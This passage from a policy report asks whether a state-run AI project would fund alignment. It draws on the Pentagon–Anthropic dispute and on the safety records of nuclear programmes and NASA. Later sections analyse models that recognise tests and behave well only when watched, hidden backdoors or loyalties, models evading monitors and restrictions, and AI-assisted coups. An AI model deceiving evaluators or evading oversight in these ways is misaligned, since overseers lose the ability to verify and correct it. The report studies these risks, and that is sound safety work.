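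The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

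Some of those barriers surely deserve to be removed, since military approvals can take a long time without making anything safer. The memo also calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback in days. This testing should catch failures that soldiers notice, but it would be much less likely to catch a model that behaves well whenever somebody is watching.

The memo mentions alignment once, under the heading "Speed Wins", where it tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" and "aligns" for documents that agree with White House policy or with Hegseth's orders, so the sentence could just mean that offices shouldn't wait until all their plans match. But the paragraph is about fielding AI in a race, so the technical sense is more likely. On that reading,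 the department would rather have a model sooner, even if it sometimes fails to do what people intend, than wait for a better one.

The memo's ranking of the two risks has some basis, since all alignment is imperfect at present and anyone who uses AI accepts some risk from it. But the memo applies that ranking to every use, including both office software and Agent Network, a flagship project that develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A faulty battle management agent could kill people before an officer could step in.

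In the speech that Lopez reported, Hegseth defined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. The memo adds that models should be free of ideological "tuning" and of usage rules that limit lawful military work. A model that gives true answers and carries out lawful orders would meet much of this report's definition of alignment, which also requires that it still do so when nobody is checking. The memo doesn't discuss models that work against their operators or use the word "safety", though it also has classified annexes.

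The Pentagon wrote the memo as a customer, buying models from companies that have already done some alignment work. The memo favors competition between small teams over central planning, so the Pentagon evidently wasn't planning a state laboratory. A government that owned the lab couldn't leave alignment to a supplier. But if it judged the lab by these metrics, the lab's managers would have little reason to give an alignment team more chips.

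### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The demand for "any lawful use" led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered.

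In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, Amodei argued mainly that AI enables practices that existing law wasn't written to deal with. On weapons, he made the engineering argument that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake would do. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

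Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to comply. When it refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

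Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the official justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and said the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here".

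Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, because the law she was applying concerned sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

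On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority judged the company's conduct and didn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for people who use deception. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three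 major cases since 2018.

In September Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had switched to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October officials confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether. BBC sources cited by 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, said the military was still using it at the start of that month, including in operations against Iran.

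The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that soldiers face uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the military phone the company for permission if it needed an exception, which no commander would want to do during a battle. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Many people who worry about alignment would also rather have elected governments than companies decide how an army fights.

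But Hegseth responded to Amodei's claim about what Claude could do reliably by asserting who was in charge. The state can have the right to decide and still decide badly. To decide well, it needs to hear from the people who know how the model fails, and this supplier suffered serious consequences for giving it that information.

The episode is also odd because the government's side did worry about unpredictable AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing called the model "unpredictable" and "a fundamental black box". The way to fix that would be to fund alignment research, especially interpretability. The Pentagon instead switched to other black-box models, although it conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than the rest. Michael told reporters that military users had found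 xAI's Grok "way faster", Vincent wrote. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

This episode supports only limited conclusions. The Pentagon never asked Anthropic to do less alignment research, and the military version of Claude kept much of its alignment training. The contract was also tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, although the company told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions in cancelled business. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

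If the government built its own models, it would not depend on a private supplier that could refuse its terms. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep its model. A government researcher who thought a model was unfit to aim weapons could object or resign, but the government would still have the model.

### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The United States has built a dangerous new technology for war before. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, had a military director and almost unlimited money, and its leaders believed they were racing an enemy. They took some dangers very seriously but were careless about others.

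In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might set fire to the air. A nuclear explosion could be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if this released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded the project's leaders that it wouldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller version in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), the year after the first test. They worked out a safety factor:

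$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy lost as radiation}}{\text{energy released by fusion}}$$

The fire goes out if the factor is above 1. Konopinski and colleagues deliberately assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than it probably was, and the factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, but only a bomb far larger than any they were considering could have heated enough air to that temperature. Even so, they called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

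This is probably the best historical evidence that a weapons project can take a global catastrophe seriously. It is weaker evidence that one would accept a delay to prevent it, because the work took a few theorists a modest amount of time and delayed nothing. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, but Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a chance. We don't know what the leaders would have done if the theorists had asked for another year.

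The physicists also had equations for the danger they feared, which alignment researchers mostly don't. Even with equations, bomb designers could be badly wrong. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert.

Dangers to the project's own staff got less attention. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction when he dropped a brick onto it. He died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later.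 Los Alamos then had its staff run such experiments by remote control from a safe distance instead of by hand.

The laboratory could have built remote controls earlier at very little cost compared with the rest of the project. The war doesn't directly explain the delay, since Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. The project's hurried habits seem to have continued after the reason for the hurry was gone, and the laboratory dropped them only after the second death.

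The contrast is sharper at Hanford, in Washington State, where the project made its plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors under contract. Its engineers gave the first one 2,004 channels for fuel, although the physicists' design needed only 1,500. In September 1944 the reactor shut down within hours of starting because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. Filling the extra channels with fuel got it running again, so DuPont's caution probably saved the project months.

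Engineers took less care with the radioactive liquid waste, which they stored in single-walled underground steel tanks as a temporary measure. The government kept adding to them during the Cold War. Hanford ended up with 177 tanks holding about 56 million gallons, and roughly a million gallons have leaked into the soil. In 2022 the Energy Department estimated that the remaining cleanup would cost between $300 billion and $640 billion. The extra fuel channels protected immediate plutonium production, whereas better tanks would have protected people decades later, when somebody else would be in charge.

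An AI project built for war would probably attend to a flaw that made a model useless in the field as quickly as Hanford attended to problems with its reactor. It would be more likely to put off work on a flaw that might matter only in a successor several generations later, as Hanford did with its waste.

### Nuclear weapons that were ready and nuclear weapons that were safe

After the war the armed services wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two goals conflict because any switch that can prevent an accident can also break and prevent a launch. If the switch fails 1% of the time, about ten missiles in a force of 1,000 won't launch, and commanders will notice those failures more than the accidents the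 switches prevent.

The usual type of atomic bomb has explosives all around its plutonium core, and they must go off at many points at once to squeeze it evenly. In a crash or a fire, they would probably go off at one point first. American designers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion bigger than four pounds of TNT. Early bombs didn't need this rule because crews kept the core apart until shortly before use. It became necessary when the armed services wanted weapons they could use faster, with the core sealed inside.

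The government did pay to solve it. During a moratorium on nuclear tests, Los Alamos ran a few dozen very small experiments in 1960 and 1961 to check whether its weapons were one-point safe. The work proved effective in real accidents. Bombers carrying four bombs each crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Explosives went off in two of the bombs at Palomares and all four at Thule, scattering plutonium, but none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion.

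The warhead for the Polaris submarine missile shows why commanders were wary. It wasn't one-point safe at first, so its designers put a neutron-absorbing wire in the core, which a motor would pull out when the weapon was armed. But the wire became brittle. If it had snapped, the warhead would have been a dud, so the Navy had to replace a large number of the warheads.

Electronic locks met more resistance. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, some guarded by only one young American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers feared that the codes wouldn't arrive in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. American submarine missiles had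 no such locks during the Cold War.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear arsenal to test two theories. The first is that an organization can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups and train constantly. The second is that complicated, tightly connected systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Sagan expected the arsenal to support the first theory, since nobody wanted an accidental nuclear war, but he found a long list of near misses.

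Several of these happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service. Launching one was supposed to require crews in two separate control centres, but only one centre was ready, so its staff improvised a way around the rule. At a base in Minnesota, a guard mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was itself a safety measure, which illustrates Sagan's point that each backup adds another part that can fail in a way nobody expected.

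The United States was slow to replace its older nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical parts, had designed a much safer electrical system. It blocked all power to the detonators until the weapon received a unique signal, and parts of it would fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. In November 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, urged the government to change or retire the older bombs. Sixteen years later, a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had the safer electrical system. Only about a quarter had explosives that were unlikely to go off in a crash or fire. The Navy had chosen the more sensitive explosive even for its newest Trident warhead, because it weighed less for the same energy and so allowed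 the missile to fly farther or carry more warheads.

The record is better than this delay suggests, since no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That was partly design and partly luck, and Sagan is probably right that people inside the system had strong reasons to credit the design. No private company ever sold nuclear weapons, so we can't know whether one would have moved faster than the Air Force and Navy did. The services promptly funded some safety measures but put off others for years when they reduced range, payload or readiness. Alignment research would take chips and time from an AI project, so it would often be put off too.

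### Weapons that obey

Defenders of military development can reasonably reply that armies need reliable machines more than anyone else does. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen on their own side. A comparable mistake by a company's chatbot would only lose the company a customer. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing and for systems that act as their commanders and operators intend. A system that can't do this should break off the attack or seek instructions from its operator. This standard, set by the people who would use the weapons, is very close to this report's definition of alignment.

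An army has a further reason to spend on alignment, because foreign militaries will look hard for inputs that make the army's models fail. A company's customers rarely try to do that. The Pentagon has also learned not to depend on one supplier, and Michael said depending on one was a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic. If three models each fail 1% of the time independently, all three fail together once in a million tries. But models from different labs learn from much of the same text by similar methods. If they share a flaw, all three could fail together 1% of the time, which is the problem Sagan found with backups.

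Ordinary reliability testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. If a guidance system passes 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times. A model that could recognize a test and behave well only during it would pass the same 3,000 trials.

Suppose there is a chance $p$ that a model is deceptive, and a deceptive model gives itself away in each test with probability $f$, because it sometimes mistakes a test for the real thing. If an honest model always passes, then after $n$ passes the chance that the model is deceptive is

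$$\frac{p(1-f)^n}{p(1-f)^n + (1-p)}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive before testing, and a deceptive model would slip up in one test out of a hundred, passing 500 tests reduces that chance to 0.07%. If it would slip up in only one out of a thousand, the chance falls only to about 6%. If it would never slip up, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could already tell tests from real use much better than random guessing, though not as well as people could. This is a particular problem for armies, which seldom see a weapon used in a real war before they have to rely on it.

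Other military habits carry over better. Militaries use locks that need a code from elsewhere, and require two people to act together, because whoever holds the weapon may be disloyal. An AI project can apply the same idea by having one model check another's work, keeping the most dangerous permissions with people, and recording everything. Carlsmith counts this kind of oversight as alignment research, and a defence ministry would probably be quicker than a software company to see why it matters. But a capable model, unlike a bomb, might search for a way around its restrictions, and an army in a hurry would be under constant pressure to give its models more permissions.

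The fear of sabotage might help most with the hardest part of the problem. Michael warned in his memo that a supplier's model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", meaning planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Finding a backdoor requires searching inside a model for something that doesn't show up in tests, and detecting a model that became deceptive by accident in training would require much the same search. If the Pentagon feared backdoors enough to fund those methods, it would be funding alignment research, even if it called it something else. If the government trained the models itself, it would no longer have to worry about suppliers, but it would still have to worry about foreign spies.

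## Official caution and the fear of losing control

Deadlines and rivals push a state project toward speed, but officials have reasons to be more careful than executives. The public blames officials for visible accidents and gives them little credit for working fast. A government that claims the sole right to use force in its territory should also fear a powerful AI that nobody controls. Fear of blame or of losing control could lead a government to fund more alignment research, but either could also lead it to spend the money on something else.

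### Blame and drug approval

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. Civil servants have even less reason to take risks, because their salary stays the same if they release a successful model early, while a company executive who does so may make a fortune.

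Drug approval is the standard example of official caution. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration can err by approving a drug that hurts people or by holding up one that would have saved them. If an approved drug hurts patients, they sue and Congress holds hearings. Patients who die waiting for a drug die of an illness they already had, and their families may never learn that the drug existed. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, began holding up thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal, but reviewers don't get medals for approving a good drug six months early.

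Suppose that delaying a model by a month would prevent an expected $10 billion of accidents but cost the public $20 billion in lost benefits. The public would be better off without the delay. But an official might expect to be blamed for a tenth of the harm from accidents and only a hundredth of the harm from delay. That official would weigh $1 billion against $0.2 billion and choose the delay, which would give the alignment team another month to work.

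Officials act faster when the public can see who suffers from a delay. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made experimental drugs easier to get. Daniel Carpenter found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage.

Delay would be very visible in a race with China, because newspapers would report it if a Chinese model overtook the American one. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, critics attacked President Eisenhower for letting the country fall behind. If officials expect the public to blame them for a tenth of the harm from delay too, they expect blame for $1 billion of harm if they release the model now and $2 billion if they delay, so they release it now.

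### Reviews without research

Drug regulation produces research. Since 1962 companies have had to show in controlled trials that a new drug works before they can sell it, so they run and pay for the trials. A national AI project wouldn't depend on sales, and its reviewers and researchers would work for the same government. Drug companies also know how to run a trial, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a capable model isn't hiding its intentions. An official who asked for such proof might get new research or only a long document.

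A signed checklist might satisfy an official who mainly fears blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how organizations protect themselves by following fixed procedures, so that nobody has to answer for a judgment. If a model later caused a disaster, the checklist would show that the official had done everything the rules required.

Reviews would slow capabilities research, but they would raise alignment's share only if the people and chips freed went to alignment. The imaginary state project has 300 units of research effort, 15 of them for alignment. Suppose new reviews cut its capabilities work by a third. The table gives alignment's share of all 300 units the government pays for.

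| What happens to the freed effort | Alignment | Capabilities | Reviews and waiting | Alignment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new reviews, so none is freed | 15 | 285 | 0 | 5% |
| Reviews and waiting absorb it all | 15 | 190 | 95 | 5% |
| Alignment staff have to write reviews too | 10 | 190 | 100 | 3.3% |
| Alignment gets 30 units of it | 45 | 190 | 65 | 15% |
| Alignment gets all of it | 110 | 190 | 0 | 37% |

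The alignment share could easily fall, because the people best qualified to write a safety review are often the ones doing the research.

Delay has some value even if alignment gets no extra resources. The project now takes 18 months to make the capabilities progress it used to make in 12, so its alignment researchers finish 22.5 units of work in that time instead of 15. But this helps only if no rival uses the extra months to get ahead.

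When a review stops a training run, the freed effort is easier to redirect if AI systems do the research, because managers can reassign the chips the same day. A project with alignment experiments ready to run could get a lot done during a month's delay.

### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme shows that a cautious state organization can do research and still work quickly. It began in 1946 with a small group of naval officers led by Captain Hyman Rickover. Within seven years their organization was running the country's first power reactor, according to Krahn, in *Naval Reactors (NR)*. Rickover stayed in charge for almost 34 years. By the time NASA (2003) studied it, the programme had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

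The programme's technical staff can stop work. Before anyone tests a new reactor, representatives of the shipyard, the design laboratory, the ship's crew and the office in charge, Naval Reactors, must all agree on the procedures. Any of them can halt a test that looks unsafe, and they know enough to use this power well. In 2003 about 300 of the 380 people at headquarters were engineers. Every manager, including the head of public communications, had training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

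The director serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American military. Bowman (2003), who was then the director, explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that President Reagan signed an order preserving the office's powers when Rickover retired in 1982, and that Congress later put them into law. A president with a four-year term might count only a fifth of a danger spread over 20 years, while a director with an eight-year term would count two fifths, and one who expected to stay as long as Rickover did would count all of it.

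Naval Reactors is also responsible for each reactor from design to the disposal of its radioactive parts. An engineer who approves a weak valve may have to deal with it ten years later, whereas the people who put Hanford's waste in temporary tanks could leave the leaks to their successors. The director personally supervises a new plant's first tests at sea.

The programme produces a lot of paper because engineers have to put every recommendation and every serious disagreement in writing, but two laboratories with about 5,500 employees between them do the technical work behind the documents. For each design, one laboratory leads the work and the other reviews it. The companies that run the laboratories get a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

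Staff also report small problems before they become big ones. In 1991 government auditors read more than 1,700 reports from the programme's land-based test reactors and found that most described trivial faults such as blown fuses and loose wires. An alignment team would benefit from the same habit, because a model's small lie in testing may be the only warning of a much bigger one.

### NASA's shuttles

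NASA belonged to the same government and employed thousands of good engineers, but it lost two space shuttles. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA to wait because the cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, partly blamed pressure to keep to the launch schedule.

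The commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office. NASA opened one that July but gave it no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, whose funding still came mostly from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA still hadn't fixed it. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in a similar position because it had to ask for chips from leaders whose plans its findings might have slowed.

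In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. They estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was 400 times larger than any debris the model was designed for. Managers were also trying to meet a deadline for the next section of the International Space Station. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people.

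The board found that procedures had gradually replaced independent checks, producing masses of data but little real communication. NASA tracked 5,396 separate hazards on the shuttle, yet the programme's manager had a safety staff of one. In 2000 NASA presented a set of safety upgrades to Congress, then deferred or rejected nearly all of them. It also hadn't tested how well the wing's panels could withstand a large piece of foam, though it could have done so at any time in those 22 years. When the board ran the test after the accident, the foam knocked a hole about 16 inches wide in a panel.

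Few agencies had more reason to fear blame than NASA, since millions of people had seen Challenger break apart on television. That fear led NASA to create new offices and procedures, but schedule pressure eventually compromised safety again. Warwick reported that the board investigating the later Columbia accident had "no confidence" that extra vigilance would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

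So the board asked for changes in who held power. It made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. One recommendation was to set up an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's engineering standards. Only the authority could waive a standard, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

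### Why the Navy did better

Both programmes belonged to the state and relied heavily on private contractors, so neither ownership nor contracting explains the difference. Safety records differ even within one government department. Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Energy Department. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, left Naval Reactors out of its review of lessons from the Columbia accident because the programme's safety was already known to be strong.

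The Columbia board thought the Navy did better mainly because it separated technical decisions from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. But NASA found that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle programme than the Navy's separate programme for preventing submarine floods. The director of Naval Reactors controls both projects and engineering, and the reactor safety section has no special veto. Putting safety and schedule under one boss seems to work if the boss is an engineer who hears bad news directly and stays long enough to face the consequences.

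A national AI project couldn't count on a boss like that, since a president might choose its director for loyalty or speed. The board's remedy makes more sense for an organization that might get the wrong director. There is some evidence that such independence works. The board praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch and faces no cost or schedule pressure. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two groups may have used different rockets.

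The two programmes also wrote their rules differently. Naval Reactors set standards that its engineers could meet and allowed almost no exceptions. NASA set standards that it knew were often out of reach, and programme managers signed waivers when a design fell short. Alignment standards would also be out of reach, because nobody can currently verify that a model will never deceive its operators. A project that required such verification would have to stop, do research until it could comply, or waive the requirement. If its managers could sign their own waivers, they would have little reason to choose the research.

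An AI project could copy only so much from the Navy. Naval Reactors designs its reactors to fail slowly so that the crew has time to respond, while a model that escaped onto the internet might leave people very little time. Rickover's engineers also understood the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. And the main independent safety review of Naval Reactors covers only new reactor designs, so a bad director could do a lot of damage before anybody outside noticed.

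### Fear of an AI that nobody commands

In 1919, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Governments disarm private armies to protect this monopoly, and Kennedy's coded locks on nuclear weapons had a similar purpose. A government that lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI model could lose its ability to govern, while a company that lost control of its model could go bankrupt.

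Officials can fear losing control of AI without caring much about humanity. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (Herd, 2025) argues that states probably won't act on the risk of extinction out of moral duty, but will want control once they see advanced AI as a source of power. Herd also thinks governments tend to be more patient than companies, but would probably make the race worse. A rival's AI could also threaten a state's monopoly on force, so a frightened government may both rush development and try to control its own systems.

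President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, signed on June 5, 2026, shows both impulses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay" and to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum calls a system reliable if it does what it is supposed to under given conditions, and robust if it keeps working in conditions its designers didn't plan for. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that the system pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

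Steerability and controllability cover much of alignment research, including training methods, interpretability and monitoring. This is a clear improvement on the Pentagon's January strategy, which mentioned alignment only to warn against waiting for it. Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties, but the paragraph containing that instruction specifies no funding amount and depends on what Congress provides. It also sets no deadline, while four of the other five paragraphs in its section set one of 120 days.

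The memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or change a system the military depends on, but it doesn't discuss a model that resists its operators. Its definition of responding to an AI incident covers poor performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and attacks, so a model that performed perfectly while secretly working toward its own goal might never count as an incident.

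Outside experts disagree about whether the memorandum is cautious. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) treats it as a loosening of the rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a shift toward caution, along with an order issued three days earlier that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. He thinks one cause was evidence of models getting around the limits people set. If Klare is right, fear of losing control has already changed American policy, but so far it has produced firmer commitments to testing than to research.

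### Obedience and alignment

It matters what the government wants to steer its models toward. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. That requires more than literal obedience. A model ordered to keep enemy drones out of a valley could obey by jamming every radio signal there, but the commander didn't intend to ground the army's own medical helicopters.

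Even a state that wanted only obedience would have to pay for a lot of alignment research. A model with hidden goals might follow orders until it had a chance to pursue those goals, which would be as bad for the state as for anyone else. The state would need interpretability to look for such goals, training methods to prevent them, and monitoring in case both failed. These make up much of the alignment work that matters in the window.

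Obedience differs from alignment when the person giving the orders should not be giving them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Perfectly obedient machines would have followed the order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

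A model that helped a general carry out a coup would also be misaligned by this report's definition. The state is the developer in a national project, so the model would be following its user's intentions and acting against its developer's. A government that feared its own officers would therefore fund research on models that refuse unlawful orders. A president who wanted no limits on his own orders would not fund that research, and officials who objected to limits a supplier put in a contract might not want similar limits built into the model.

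| Research | Would a state that wanted only obedience fund it? |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a model hides its intentions | Yes |
| Making models accept correction and shutdown | Yes |
| Working out what a vague order means | Yes, for military tasks |
| Making models refuse unlawful orders | Only if leaders feared their own officers |
| Making models treat outsiders well when nobody orders it | Very little |
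| Making models trustworthy when nobody can supervise them | Only if officials doubted their controls |

The most worrying gap is in research on models that nobody can supervise. A state can control today's models fairly cheaply by monitoring them, limiting their permissions and keeping a way to shut them down. Much of this counts as alignment research, so a project that spent its whole alignment budget on it could still report spending a respectable share on alignment. But these methods become weaker as models get better at evading them, and people would then depend more on what the models are motivated to do. A deceptive model would try to convince officials that they were already in control, and officials who believed this would see little reason to pay for research on models they couldn't supervise.

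## Secrecy and technical expertise

Officials who want to know whether their models are deceiving them need people who can find out and are free to report it. A state project could have fewer such people than the labs do now, even if it paid for more alignment research. In the earlier example, the private labs do 25 units of alignment work at a quality of 1. A state project that did 40 units would still accomplish less if the quality of its work fell below 0.625. Secrecy and a loss of experts could both lower quality, though sharing findings that the labs now keep from each other would raise it.

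### Fewer people looking for mistakes

Suppose an alignment method has a hidden flaw, and each group that studies it independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one group finds it is 89% with ten groups but only 49% with three. Three groups inside one project might do worse, because they would probably share data, tools and assumptions.

In the early 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, designed the Clipper chip in secret. The chip was meant to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with a warrant recover the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype device and found that users could block investigators' access. The chip checked the access data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fake data until some passed, usually in less than an hour.

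The same agency has also been far ahead of outsiders. By 1974 it knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, which IBM's engineers had also found while designing a new encryption standard. IBM strengthened the standard against the attack and, at the agency's request, kept the method secret. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. So a secret organization can do excellent research, but other cipher designers did not know about this method for more than fifteen years.

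In the summer of 2025, rival labs OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misalignment and made-up facts, looking for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Two teams within a merged project could do the same, but Forethought points out that such a project would leave fewer outsiders with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought thinks this would also make it easier to hide secret loyalties in a model, which are dispositions to serve one person or group against everyone else.

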